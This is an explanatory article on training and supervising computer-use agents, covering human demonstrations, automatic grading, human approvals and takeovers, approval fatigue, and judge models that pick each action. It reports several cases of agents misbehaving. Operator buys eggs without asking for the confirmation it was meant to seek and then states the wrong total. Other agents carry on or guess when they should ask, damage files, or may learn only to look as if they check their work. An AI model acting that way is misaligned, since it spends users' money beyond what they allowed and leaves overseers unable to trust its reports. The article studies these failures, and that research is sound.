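None of these figures is a success rate. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to invite common misconceptions, the answers from WebGPT's best model were true 75% of the time, and true and informative 54% of the time. WebGPT could only search and follow links, so it could make 64 attempts and discard 63 without doing harm, but an agent that files expense claims can't do that in a live system.

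### Human data for desktop agents

The number of demonstrations seems to matter less for desktop agents than what developers do with them. In *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, He, Jin and Liu (2026) started with only 312 human trajectories. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet propose alternatives to the actions people had taken, and trained their model, PC Agent-E, on the enlarged set. Its success rate on WindowsAgentArena-V2, a benchmark of Windows tasks, rose by a relative 141%, to a relative 10% above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

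The alternative actions show that a task can have several good next steps, so the model doesn't have to learn one person's habits as the only right way. But they apply to screens that a person reached on a successful route. Unlike DAgger's labels, they don't show the agent how to recover from the screens that its own errors lead to.

Training on more human recordings can make an agent worse. AgentNet, the largest public collection, has about 22,500 human trajectories. The *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* found that further training on it cut the OSWorld success rate of UI-TARS 7B, an existing computer-use model, from 26.3% to between 8% and 10%. The report promotes a rival dataset of 93,000 synthetic trajectories, so its developers had some interest in AgentNet performing poorly.

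The team that collected the same recordings used them successfully to train OpenCUA, after adding written reasoning to each human action, including reflection on earlier errors. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 34.8% on OSWorld-Verified. The added reasoning may explain the different outcome, since a recording of clicks doesn't show why the person clicked. The new examples may also have disrupted behavior UI-TARS had already learned.

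*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected human ratings of desktop agents on a fairly large scale. On its website, users set their own task, watch two anonymous agents do it on identical computers and choose the better one. Removing unsuitable tasks and very weak agents left 2,201 votes on 12 agents. The platform had 1,058 users.

They used the votes to rank the agents with the same formula that turns comparisons into reward scores, but gave each agent one strength value instead of scoring each attempt. Claude Sonnet 4 came first and Gemini 2.5 Pro last, with a gap that implies users would prefer Claude about seven times in eight. Several agents ranked differently than on OSWorld, partly because users set a wider range of tasks. Users judged that even the top two agents, both now old, did only about 52% of their tasks correctly.

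### Training with automatic grading

Many developers now combine imitation with automatic rewards. In *UI-Mate* (2026), for example, a model first imitates trajectories verified to achieve every required outcome. It then practises in environments that grade the finished task, which is meant to improve planning and recovery from errors.

Obtaining the grade is difficult because, as *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) points out, real desktops rarely provide a reliable signal that a task is complete. In *Echoverse*, a Microsoft project, Pandya, Gupta and colleagues dealt with this by building their own applications, including working imitations of e-mail, banking, health-record and code-hosting systems, plus two collections of awkward date pickers and search filters.

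Because the researchers own the database behind each application, they can compare its contents before and after an attempt. If the agent was supposed to book a room for three people, the grader looks for that booking. A language model makes the final comparison using only the outcome and the reference, not the agent's account of what it did.

GPT-5.4 attempted the tasks, and the researchers kept 21,009 trajectories that passed the check. Training a model with 9 billion parameters to imitate them raised its average success over 14 sets of test tasks from 36.5% to 67.1%, compared with 80.7% for GPT-5.4. People wrote the starting scenarios and supervised the construction, but nobody had to label each attempt.

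This large gain came from imitating another model, so the method still has imitation's weakness. Pandya and colleagues note that a trajectory with no mistakes doesn't show how to correct one. Adding GPT-5.4's failures to the training data wouldn't solve this, because the smaller model makes different mistakes, such as repeatedly clicking a control that doesn't respond.

They therefore continued with reinforcement learning, in which the smaller model learned from its own attempts. A second judge also scored each step by whether the action had taken effect. On 125 held-out tasks, the score rose from 58.8% to 68.0%. That is a gain of 11 or 12 tasks, so part of it may be luck.

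The skills transferred only partly to real websites. When the model ran through a service that avoids blocks on automated traffic, imitation raised its success rate on WebVoyager, a benchmark of public websites, from 66.5% to 71.5%. On Online-Mind2Web, a similar benchmark, the rate rose from 40.5% to 43.4%. Increasing the training data from about 6,400 to 20,000 trajectories in the same applications barely changed the WebVoyager score and slightly lowered the Online-Mind2Web score, but adding new applications still helped.

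Automatic grading also needs maintenance. On the imitation lodging site, a faulty guest-count control let only 48% of the affected bookings go through, and repairing it raised the share to 78%. In the chat application, the checks had drifted so far from the data that only 34% of the tasks could be graded, and realigning them raised this to 99%. Training on the faulty versions would have punished the agent for correct work. People rating attempts would probably have spotted many of these problems, so removing human labels moves some of the work to building and repairing the environment.

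### Whether training makes agents reliable

The training results above are preferences or average success rates, not pass^k, so they don't show whether training made agents reliable on tasks they had completed only sometimes, or only made them succeed sometimes on tasks they had always failed.

Still, the average success rate limits what pass^k can be. If attempts are independent and the average is *p*, pass^k lies between *p*^*k*, reached when all tasks are equally difficult, and *p*, reached when each task either always succeeds or always fails. For the imitation stage at Microsoft, pass^2 was therefore at most 36.5% before training and at least 45.0% afterwards, so it must have risen, barring errors in the estimates.

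The averages don't show whether pass^5, the chance of succeeding on all five attempts, rose. It was at most 36.5% before training and could have been as low as 13.6% afterwards. For the reinforcement learning stage, the averages don't show whether even pass^2 rose, since it could have been as high as 58.8% before and as low as 46.2% after. A fall seems unlikely in either case, but confirming a rise would require repeated runs of the same tasks before and after training.

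The way reinforcement learning works gives some reason for optimism. In Microsoft's version, the model attempts the same task eight times. Training then makes the actions in attempts that scored above the average more likely and those in the other attempts less likely. The model learns little from the outcomes if all the attempts fail or all succeed, so Pandya and colleagues sampled each candidate task four times beforehand and kept only those that the model had solved one, two or three times.

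That should raise the agent's success rate on a task from 50% towards 90%, but the same filter often removes tasks that the agent still sometimes fails. If the agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time, it has a 66% chance of passing all four preliminary attempts, in which case the task drops out of the training pool. Yet a user who gave the agent that task ten times would have a 65% chance of seeing at least one failure. More preliminary attempts would keep more of these tasks in the pool but would take more compute.

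### What raters miss

A rater who watches a recording sees only what appeared on the screen, so the unsaved file in the spreadsheet example would be easy to miss. The WebGPT raters had a similar problem with text. They found subtle false statements hard to spot, so Nakano and colleagues didn't measure how often the model made them. Raters judged only whether a reliable source or common knowledge supported each claim, which is easier than checking whether it is true. But this rewards the model for picking sources that look convincing, even if they don't fairly represent the evidence.

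Pairs of WebGPT raters agreed on which answer was better 73% of the time, counting a tie against a preference as half an agreement. If every pair of answers had a right choice and raters made independent errors, each rater would be right about 84% of the time. Five contractors supplied about half of the data, so their personal preferences also had a considerable influence on the reward model.

Raters agree much more when they have specific requirements to check. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students graded attempts by three computer-use agents against each item of a rubric. Two annotators agreed 89.2% to 98.6% of the time, depending on the agent, on whether an attempt had fully succeeded. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because most attempts by a weak agent fail. But kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was still between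 0.77 and 0.88. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since both annotators can miss the same error.

Preferences also reflect more than success. For the desktop votes in Computer Agent Arena, Wang and colleagues found that correctness was the main influence, but users also favoured agents that interacted with them and corrected their own mistakes, even when they completed about as much of the task. OpenAI's Operator ranked above an agent called CoAct-1, although users judged 37.4% of its attempts correct, compared with 41.8% for CoAct-1. (The gap in their scores is small, and CoAct-1 had only 110 votes.)

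Training on voters' preference for visible self-correction could make agents more reliable if it teaches them to repair errors, but it could also teach them just to look as if they are checking their work. A reward model trained on votes alone can't distinguish real repair from the appearance of checking, so it would help to collect a separate judgement of whether each attempt was correct, as Computer Agent Arena does.

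### What the labels cost

A WebGPT demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10. The full set took roughly 1,550 hours for demonstrations and 3,590 hours for comparisons, which together equal about two and a half years of full-time work by one person. The median OSWorld 2.0 task takes a skilled person more than six times as long as a WebGPT demonstration.

DAgger's labels are especially time-consuming because the expert has to label every state the agent visits. At 30 seconds a step, an attempt of 318 steps would take more than two and a half hours to label. The guarantee by Ross and colleagues also requires more rounds of new labels as tasks get longer.

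*Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 attempts by programming agents, totaling more than 63,000 steps. The researchers judged that annotating them entirely by hand would be too expensive, so Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then reviewed each complete trajectory and made the final decisions.

Some researchers leave people out of the labelling. In *ComputerSD* (2026), a strong model scores every step of an agent's attempts and adds guidance. A smaller model learns to do the same, then provides feedback while the agent trains. This makes it practical to label every step, but any errors that the strong model makes consistently will carry over into the agent's training.

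Another way to save money is to store people's advice instead of retraining the model. *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) describes a browser agent that keeps expert feedback in a knowledge base and consults it during later tasks. The researchers chose this partly because training on demonstrations and corrections needs a lot of data before it improves the agent at all.

People can also focus on correcting the step where an attempt went wrong. For *CUADebug* (2026), annotators confirmed how each attempt had failed, found the earliest step that introduced the problem, and wrote what the agent should have done there. One such correction could be more useful than hundreds of labels on steps that were already fine. The annotator still has to read through the screenshots, actions and reasoning to find the right step, which may take longer than writing the correction if the attempt is long.

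## People who answer, correct and approve while the agent works

When an annotator finds the step where an expense claim went wrong, the correction may help the next version of the agent, but the accounts department already has the wrong claim. Someone who is present while the agent works can fix the amount before the agent submits the claim. The agent and its user together then repair a larger share of errors, without any change to the model.

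### Questions, plan edits, takeovers and approvals

A person can answer the agent's questions, edit its plan, take over the mouse and keyboard, or approve an action before the agent carries it out. Magentic-UI, a research interface for supervising a computer-use agent, supports all four. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a person buying museum tickets, who can change the plan to use the museums' own websites, navigate a page where the agent struggles, and approve the payment.

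| Kind of help | Who starts it | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | Agent | Missing or ambiguous instructions | Mistakes the agent doesn't suspect |
| Plan edit | User | A wrong method or a missing step | A click in the wrong place |
| Takeover | Either | A stuck agent, a login, an awkward menu | Errors made while nobody is watching |
| Approval | Agent or harness | A wrong payment, message or deletion | Errors that the request doesn't show |

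For the expense claim, the agent might ask which of two trips the user means. The user might add a step for checking the company's guidelines, log in to the portal personally and approve the final submission. If the agent has copied the wrong amount from a receipt, the user can catch the error only by comparing the claim with the receipt before approving it.

Asking questions matters most when the agent can't find the missing information by itself. In *AmbiBench* (2026), which tested phone agents, AutoGLM completed 65.2% of tasks with detailed instructions but none with ambiguous instructions, because it had no way to ask. Fairy was weaker at carrying out tasks but could ask, and it did better than AutoGLM when the instructions were ambiguous.

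### When people step in

Guo and colleagues studied when and why people interrupt a web agent. Their 20 participants, aged 20 to 30, each did 20 tasks with a GPT-4o agent in a Chrome extension. Everyone did the same ten tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and chose the other ten themselves. The extension highlighted each proposed action, and the user could let it proceed, pause the agent or take over. Participants could try a task up to three times and chose which attempt to submit, so the 400 recorded sessions may make the collaboration look smoother than it was.

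On the shared tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the person took 1.6. On the tasks people chose themselves, the averages were 6.1 and 0.9. (These averages imply about 500 human actions in total, but the paper gives 1,476, so it is unclear how much work people did.)

Some interventions corrected the agent's errors, such as picking a location filter before finishing a product search or repeating an action that had no effect. Others added preferences that the user hadn't stated. For example, people who asked for toothpaste often didn't mention a brand until they saw the agent choosing one. Users also took over when the agent struggled with drop-down menus or CAPTCHAs, which websites use to block automated visitors.

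The researchers grouped participants by how often they stepped in, how much they did, how late they did it and whether they handed control back:

- Takeover users stepped in rarely and late, then usually finished the task themselves.
- Hands-on users stepped in often and alternated with the agent.
- Hands-off users almost never stepped in.
- Collaborative users stepped in selectively and earlier, and consistently handed control back.

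The researchers chose the number of groups, and with 20 participants, each group averages only about five people, so another study could easily find different patterns. Still, the differences suggest that an agent can't rely on every user to watch it equally closely.

Guo and colleagues trained models to predict when users would intervene, and the best was right on 85.3% of 251 test steps. But users intervened on only 37 of those steps, so a model that never predicted an intervention would have been just as accurate. The trained model correctly predicted eight interventions, missed the other 29, and predicted eight that didn't happen. The paper's headline improvement of 61.4 percentage points is over the same model before training, which predicted an intervention at almost every step.

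Gemini 2.5 Pro, given two examples and time to reason, raised about 95 alarms to catch 21 of the 37 interventions. With predictions this weak, an agent must either interrupt its user constantly or miss most of the moments when the user would have stepped in.

Even so, users liked having fewer interruptions. The researchers built a version of the agent that asks for help only when the model predicts that the user will intervene, and 16 people tried it, including four of the original 20. Their ratings on six questions about usefulness averaged 36.8% higher than the earlier ratings of the original agent. These ratings compare the opinions of two mostly different groups and don't show whether the new version completed more tasks.

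### Revising the plan

*PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps the agent's plan on the screen as an editable list. The user can rewrite the steps, type an instruction or mark the correct button on a screenshot. Plover then proposes a revised plan that changes only the steps the agent hasn't carried out yet, so a correction doesn't discard finished work. All six people who tried an early prototype found marking the screenshot a more precise way to point out a place on the screen than using words.

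Plover also stops the agent when it repeats its actions and the screenshots hardly change, then proposes a way to recover. A check like this could have caught the agent that clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times.

To test how many failures a person could repair, the researchers chose 38 OSWorld-Verified tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed in earlier tests. The agent passed 12 of them in Plover without help. The paper's first author then helped it with the other 26, and it completed 17, partly completed six and failed three. The researchers concluded that 88% of the failures were recoverable, but they included partial successes, and 65% ended in full success.

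These tasks needed an average of 2.04 interventions, each taking less than 30 seconds. That is about a minute of correcting per task, not counting the time spent watching the agent and working out what had gone wrong.

Venkatesan and colleagues call the result an upper bound, since an ordinary user wouldn't know the system as well as its designer. The help may also account for less of the improvement than it seems. The agent completed 12 of the original 38 tasks just by trying again in a different harness, so it might have completed some of the remaining 26 with one more unaided run, which the researchers didn't try.

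The failures that were hard to repair usually began with a bad plan that had affected later steps. To prevent these, the user would probably have needed to correct the plan before the agent started.

### Agents that carry on when they should ask

All of this help works only if the agent detects that it is likely to be wrong and asks, or the person notices what the agent missed. The earlier OSWorld experiment avoided this difficulty because its simulated user had information about what the checker required.

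Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, studied people for whom noticing problems is especially hard. Eight blind users kept a diary for three weeks while using an agent in their everyday work on Windows. They gave it 1,258 commands in 12 applications and followed its progress through their screen readers, which read out the screen piece by piece. The agent, running on GPT-5, completed 52.5% of the commands, partly completed 34.3% and failed at the rest. Four other models later repeated the commands and completed between 37.9% and 48.5%. All five models are now old, so current agents would probably do better.

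Partly completed commands were 68.3% finished on average, which can make the missing part hard to notice. A user might ask for Arial at size 14 and get Arial at the old size. GPT-5 dropped one of the user's requirements like this in about a fifth of these cases. In another 17.6%, it stopped too early or failed to recognise when to stop. It once kept adding new sheets to an Excel workbook after making the one the user wanted. It also wrongly told a user that Word had no setting for custom margins.

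Kodandaram and colleagues say that many failures occurred because agents continued instead of pausing, asking for clarification or adapting to a correction, but they don't count these failures separately. One participant said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." Some participants kept the agent away from banking, passwords and personal documents, so the success rates cover only the tasks participants were willing to give it.

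Newer models also ask users too few questions, and often about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 74 web tasks. A language model played users of different ages and backgrounds, who made each request in their own words and could answer up to five questions. The agents met an average of 68.9% of the requirements when given the original instructions, but 44.1% when given these users' versions. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement that the user had left out.

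Forcing an agent to ask may not help much either. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not recover the loss. In 59.9% of the runs that lost points, the agent had acted on what the user said and still got it wrong, which a question about missing details wouldn't necessarily prevent. In another 11.2%, the user had asked the agent to stop, for example before sending an offer, and the checker counted the unsent offer as a failure. Benchmarks can therefore penalise an agent for waiting for approval.

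Benchmarks can also reward guessing. *EgoUseBench* (2026) includes 28 tasks with ambiguous requests, in which the agent is supposed to find out which item the user means. The model Terra chose the right item in 23, but in 20 of those it chose while at least two items still fitted the request. It had received a clarifying answer in only one.

Agents could use their own confidence to decide when to ask, but the Princeton group found that it often fails to separate successes from failures. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) found that agents that did well on feasible tasks often failed to recognise contradictory ones and carried on, as agents also did on BLIND-ACT.

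### The unapproved eggs

An approval step can fail because the agent never asks for approval. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), the columnist Geoffrey Fowler described asking OpenAI's Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. It found some for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, so it moved on to Instacart. Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, he learned from his credit card app that Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 without asking him.

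Operator bought eggs for $13.19, plus delivery, fees and a tip. It reported the purchase afterwards but gave the wrong total, $19.68. It was supposed to get confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase, and OpenAI acknowledged that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards.

Another safeguard didn't help here either. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, the agent was trained to ask the user to take over when a task required a login or payment details. Fowler had logged in to the delivery services himself, which gave Operator access to the cards he had saved there, so it could spend his money without needing him to enter payment details.

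OpenAI said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests that the model itself had to recognise when to ask for confirmation. The harness could instead block every purchase until the user approves it, but it would need a reliable way to tell which click makes the purchase.

Even when Operator asks for approval before an important action, it may be too late to give the user a real choice. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised Operator on manipulative websites. It asked for confirmation before actions such as placing an order, but participants were frustrated that it had already chosen among several valid options without consulting them.

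### Fifty requests for each error

An agent could avoid unapproved purchases by asking for approval at every step, but reading the requests would take its user a long time. If the agent made an error in 2% of its steps, its user would read about 50 requests for each error. At that rate, an attempt of 318 steps, Claude Opus 4.7's average on OSWorld 2.0, would contain about six errors. Reading all 318 requests at ten seconds each would take 53 minutes, more than half the time a skilled person needs for the median task.

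After dozens of harmless requests, the user may start approving without reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. The company measured it in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, which it reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The testers worked with a coding agent and knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of an ordinary one in a request for approval. (The command never ran.)

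Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, and the user in the example waits that long for a typical error.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish this, since it was promoting an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. But even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands when their own files were at risk, they would still miss more than half.

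Anthropic also reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests, but this is weaker evidence of inattention, because a perfectly careful user would approve the same share if 3% of the requests deserved rejection. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they use judgement when they have something substantial to judge.

Approval loses most of its benefit when the user is inattentive. The agent in the example completes a 30-step task 55% of the time without help, assuming that any unrepaired error ruins the task. A user who catches 90% of the errors raises this to 94%, while one who catches 13.6% raises it only to 59%.

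People also approve actions they couldn't have judged from reading the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, whatever the script contains. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often either practice leads to damage.

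### Asking less often

An agent can save its user's attention by asking for approval only before consequential actions. If the agent in the example asks once, before it submits the result of 30 steps, 45% of its requests will cover work with at least one error. The user then has a much better reason to read the requests, but has to check 30 steps at once.

Catching an agent's mistakes is hard even for people who know the subject. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew Python each supervised a coding agent on six short tasks. In two of the six, the code had a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect. Participants had been told that the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. When they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes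 on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, fairly reliable agents would be harder to supervise well, because they produce a lot of correct work between errors.

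A better display doesn't necessarily help people judge whether an agent's answer is correct. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested one that listed the task's requirements, marked which ones the agent had met and stated the agent's assumptions. Twelve people judged answers, half of which were correct. They were right 77% of the time with the new display and 73% with the ordinary record of steps, a difference too small to mean much with so few participants.

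With the new display, participants took less time to identify wrong answers, about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they mistakenly accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6. The researchers suspect that the green check marks contributed, because the display marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's own record listed it as met. Venkatesan and colleagues similarly worry that a clear and confidently worded plan in Plover could lead users to accept the agent's progress too readily.

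## Choosing each action before it is carried out

A person who approves an agent's actions gets tired, and can usually only accept or reject the one action on offer. A judge model can check every step, and if the agent proposes several actions, the judge can pick a better one instead of just blocking a bad one. This is best-of-N applied to single steps:

1. The harness gives the model the task and the record so far, and samples N candidate actions.
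2. A judge reads the same record and picks one candidate.
3. The harness executes that action and discards the rest.
4. The harness adds the action and the new observation to the record and returns to step 1.

The agent carries out only the selected action, so the method works on a user's own machine. Choosing among whole attempts would need a separate copy of the machine for each attempt.

In theory, choosing between candidate actions could make an agent far more reliable. An agent that makes a fatal error on 1% of its steps would complete only 4% of 318-step tasks. If it generated two candidates per step, with independent errors and a perfect judge to choose between them, both would be bad at only one step in 10,000, and its success rate would rise to 97%. But candidates from the same model in the same situation often share a mistake, and judges are far from perfect.

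### When choosing improves the agent

Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, worked out how good the judge has to be. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the chance that the original agent completes the task if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then carries on as usual. Let *V*(*s*) be its chance when it also chooses this action in its usual way. The difference, *A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*), is the advantage of the action. The agent with a judge does at least as well as the original agent if

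E[*A*(*s*, *a*)] ≥ 0,

where the average covers the situations the agent reaches with the judge's help and the actions the judge picks there. In other words, the chosen actions must on average be at least as good as the ones the original agent would have taken.

The average advantage also equals the sampling gain minus the selection error. The sampling gain is how much better the best of the N candidates is than the agent's usual action, and the selection error is how much worse the judge's pick is than that best candidate.

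Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success and proposes four actions that would make this 80%, 60%, 50% and 50%. A judge that always picks the best action raises the chance of success by 20 points. One that picks the best action half the time, and otherwise picks one of the others at random, raises it by about 7 points. Picking at random among all four leaves it unchanged on average, and a judge that tends to pick the two worst actions lowers it.

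The condition applies to the situations the judge's own choices lead to, which may differ from those a developer tested the judge on. Imitation learning has a similar weakness.

### Stronger judges on terminal tasks

Bhandari and colleagues tested the method on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with four attempts per task. They paired two models that proposed actions with two stronger models that judged them. The judge saw all the candidates at once, without the reasoning behind them. Average success was as follows:

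| Agent's model | Judge | No judge | 4 candidates | 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | Kimi-K3 | 47.5% | 53.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 47.5% | 52.5% | 52.2% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | Kimi-K3 | 73.3% | 78.1% | 77.2% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 73.3% | 77.8% | 76.1% |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of 5 to 10%, but the gains in the table range from 2.8 to 10.7 points, and only one is above 6. With two candidates, the results were very similar to those without a judge. Increasing the number of candidates from four to eight helped only one of the four pairs.

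Even the largest gain required only a slight improvement at each step. If only success counts, the advantages of the actions in an attempt add up, on average, to the total gain in the success rate. Qwen's attempts with eight candidates and Kimi-K3 as judge took an average of 34 steps, so each chosen action raised the chance of success by about 0.3 percentage points on average.

The share of tasks that the agents passed in all four attempts also rose. The paper shows this in a graph without exact figures, so it is hard to tell whether the agents' consistency improved more than would be expected from their higher average success rate.

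Attempts also became about 40% shorter with four candidates and 50% shorter with eight. The judges preferred actions that edited or tested something to those that only read files. In one task, the agent had to write a C program that did the same thing as an existing compiled program. Without a judge, K2-Horizon failed all four attempts and never wrote the required file. With Kimi-K3 as judge, most of the candidates at step 47 would keep analysing the compiled program, but one would write a first draft of the C program. Kimi-K3 picked that one, and the agent went on to pass.

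The agents also got stuck in loops less often with a judge. On 36 hard tasks, Qwen repeated a failed action without changing strategy in 42% of attempts without a judge and about 25% with one, based on another model's labels. For K2-Horizon, the share fell from 24% to about 9%. This second comparison is less reliable because the researchers picked tasks that K2-Horizon had failed at least once without a judge, which makes its unaided attempts look worse than usual.

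The two agents improved for different reasons. With eight candidates, Qwen submitted wrong results in 34.6% of attempts, down from 44.9%. K2-Horizon submitted about as many wrong results as before, but it rarely ran out of room for the record, a problem that had ended 4.2% of its attempts when no judge was used.

K2-Horizon also had fewer technical failures, which include crashes of the test environment. Excluding attempts with such failures reduces its average gain from 4.6 points to 3.7 with four candidates and from 3.4 to 2.3 with eight. The judge could have contributed to the lower number of failures, since shorter attempts may give the environment less time to crash.

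With four candidates, the agent and judge together produced 3.6 to 5.7 times as many tokens per attempt as the agent alone, and with eight, 5.6 to 8.7 times as many. These figures exclude the text the judge reads, which includes the whole record at every step.

### Would the judge do better alone?

Both judges are better at these tasks than the agents they judged. Bhandari and colleagues cite public tests in another harness in which Kimi-K3 passed about 88% of the tasks and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash about 90%, though elsewhere they give 82% for DeepSeek. Their best pair of agent and judge passed 78.1%. They didn't run the judges as agents in their own harness, but they don't expect the harness to make a very large difference. A user with access to Kimi-K3 would therefore probably complete more tasks by having it do them than by having it judge another agent's actions.

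Using Kimi-K3 only as a judge doesn't obviously save money either, because it has to read the record at every step, as an agent would. It also wrote 67,000 to 98,000 tokens per attempt, while the two agents wrote 50,000 and 72,000 when each worked alone.

The experiment is still informative because the judge could choose only among actions the weaker model proposed, so Qwen and K2-Horizon must often have proposed better actions than the ones they usually took. But someone who already uses the best available model can't use a stronger model as the judge, and needs to know whether a model can improve by judging its own candidates.

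### Models that judge their own actions

*Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with TMAX-9B, a small model trained for terminal work. The model had three attempts at each of 98 tasks, with up to eight candidate actions per step. Without a judge, it succeeded 50.0% of the time.

| How the harness chose among eight candidates | Success |
|---|---|
| First command in a valid format | 49.7% |
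| TMAX-9B, seeing all the candidates at once | 51.0% |
| TMAX-9B, scoring each candidate separately | 52.4% |
| TMAX-9B, comparing candidates in pairs | 54.8% |
| TMAX-9B, trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, seeing all the candidates at once | 68.0% |

Sampling more actions and filtering out malformed ones did not help by itself. When TMAX-9B judged its own candidate actions, comparing them in pairs worked best, probably because it only had to assess one difference at a time. But eight candidates required 22 to 25 comparisons per step, and the judge generated about 126,000 tokens per attempt, compared with 600 when it saw all the candidates at once.

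The gain of 4.8 points from comparing pairs has a 95% confidence interval of −0.7 to 10.2, so this result alone doesn't establish that self-judging works. Kang and colleagues made ten comparisons of this kind across models and benchmarks, and success rose in nine and stayed the same in one. The comparisons share models and tasks, so they aren't ten independent tests, but a small improvement seems likely. Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, went from 50.9% to 56.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so the improvement isn't limited to small models.

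The study didn't test GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent, so the result with Sol as judge is open to the same objection as the pairs above. But it does show an advantage of choosing at every step. Selection among finished attempts can't do better than the unaided agent's pass@k, and TMAX-9B's pass@3 was 69.4%. With Sol choosing each action, a single attempt succeeded on almost as many tasks, and at least one of three attempts succeeded on 80.6%. A judge that chooses at every step can assemble a sequence of actions that the agent would rarely produce by itself.

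A judge that has learned from the results of past attempts doesn't have to be a better agent than the one it judges. In *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025) trained a judge, which they call a critic, on 80,000 attempts to fix software bugs. The critic learned to estimate *Q*, the chance that an attempt would succeed after a given action.

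When the critic chose among four candidate actions at each step, a specially trained Qwen model's success rate on 50 tasks rose from 22.8% to 32.4%, averaged over ten repetitions. (The agent could start again if it stopped without submitting anything.) GPT-4o's rate rose from 22.0% to 29.2%, although the critic was built from a less capable model and had not been trained on GPT-4o's attempts. These models are now old, but the result is good evidence that a judge can help an agent in ways other than being better at the task.

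Critics trained to give less weight to distant success led to shorter attempts and made the agent more likely to skip steps such as testing its fix. Gains levelled off at eight candidates, and the critic's scores rose on failed attempts too, which suggests that the agent sometimes executed actions the critic had overrated.

### Choosing among clicks

The same method works on a graphical interface, but to check a click fully, the judge also needs its position. *GTA1* (2025) describes an agent that samples several proposals in words, such as "click the blue button". A judge, which can be the same model that made the proposals, picks the best one using the screenshot and the user's request. A second model then finds the exact point to click. This keeps the judge's task simple, but the judge can't catch a misplaced click because the second model hasn't chosen the position yet.

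Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, argue that picking the highest-scoring action doesn't help when all the candidates are bad, so their critic returns comments. For example, if every candidate clicks on an inactive part of the screen, sampling several gives almost no benefit, whichever one the judge prefers.

At each step, the 8-billion-parameter critic first updates a short summary of what the agent has achieved so far. Once the agent proposes an action, the harness draws a red cross on the screenshot where the click would land. The critic then identifies what is under the cross, predicts what the click will change, and assesses whether that change helps with the task. If it finds a problem, it describes the error and the agent revises the action before carrying it out.

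To train the critic to recognise mistakes, the researchers had a model alter correct actions in 12 typical ways, such as clicking beside a button or typing before selecting the search field. They also hid the agent's stated intention in 30% of the examples, because otherwise the critic could have learned to approve any action whose stated intention was sensible.

With the critic, Gemini 3 Flash's average success rate on three benchmarks rose from 41.4% to 50.4%. Its success rate on Windows desktop tasks rose from 35.8% to 44.2%. An older open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, improved from 31.0% to 38.3% on average, but only from 35.7% to 38.0% on the Windows desktop tasks.

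Scoring two candidates and picking the better one had almost no effect on Gemini, with averages of 41.0% and 40.9% for two scoring prompts. This comparison is too weak to show a fundamental limit of scores, which is how Lee and colleagues interpret it, because it used only two candidates. On terminal tasks, choosing between two candidates made almost no difference even with a much stronger judge, but choosing among four did. The scoring judge was also an untrained version of the model they used to build their critic.

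The summaries may contribute at least as much to the improvement as the comments. On web tasks, Gemini scored 30.0% with neither comments nor summaries, 35.1% with comments alone, 42.9% with summaries alone and 45.5% with both. The summary doesn't judge any actions, so most of the gain on those tasks came from better memory. For Qwen, comments and summaries helped about equally.

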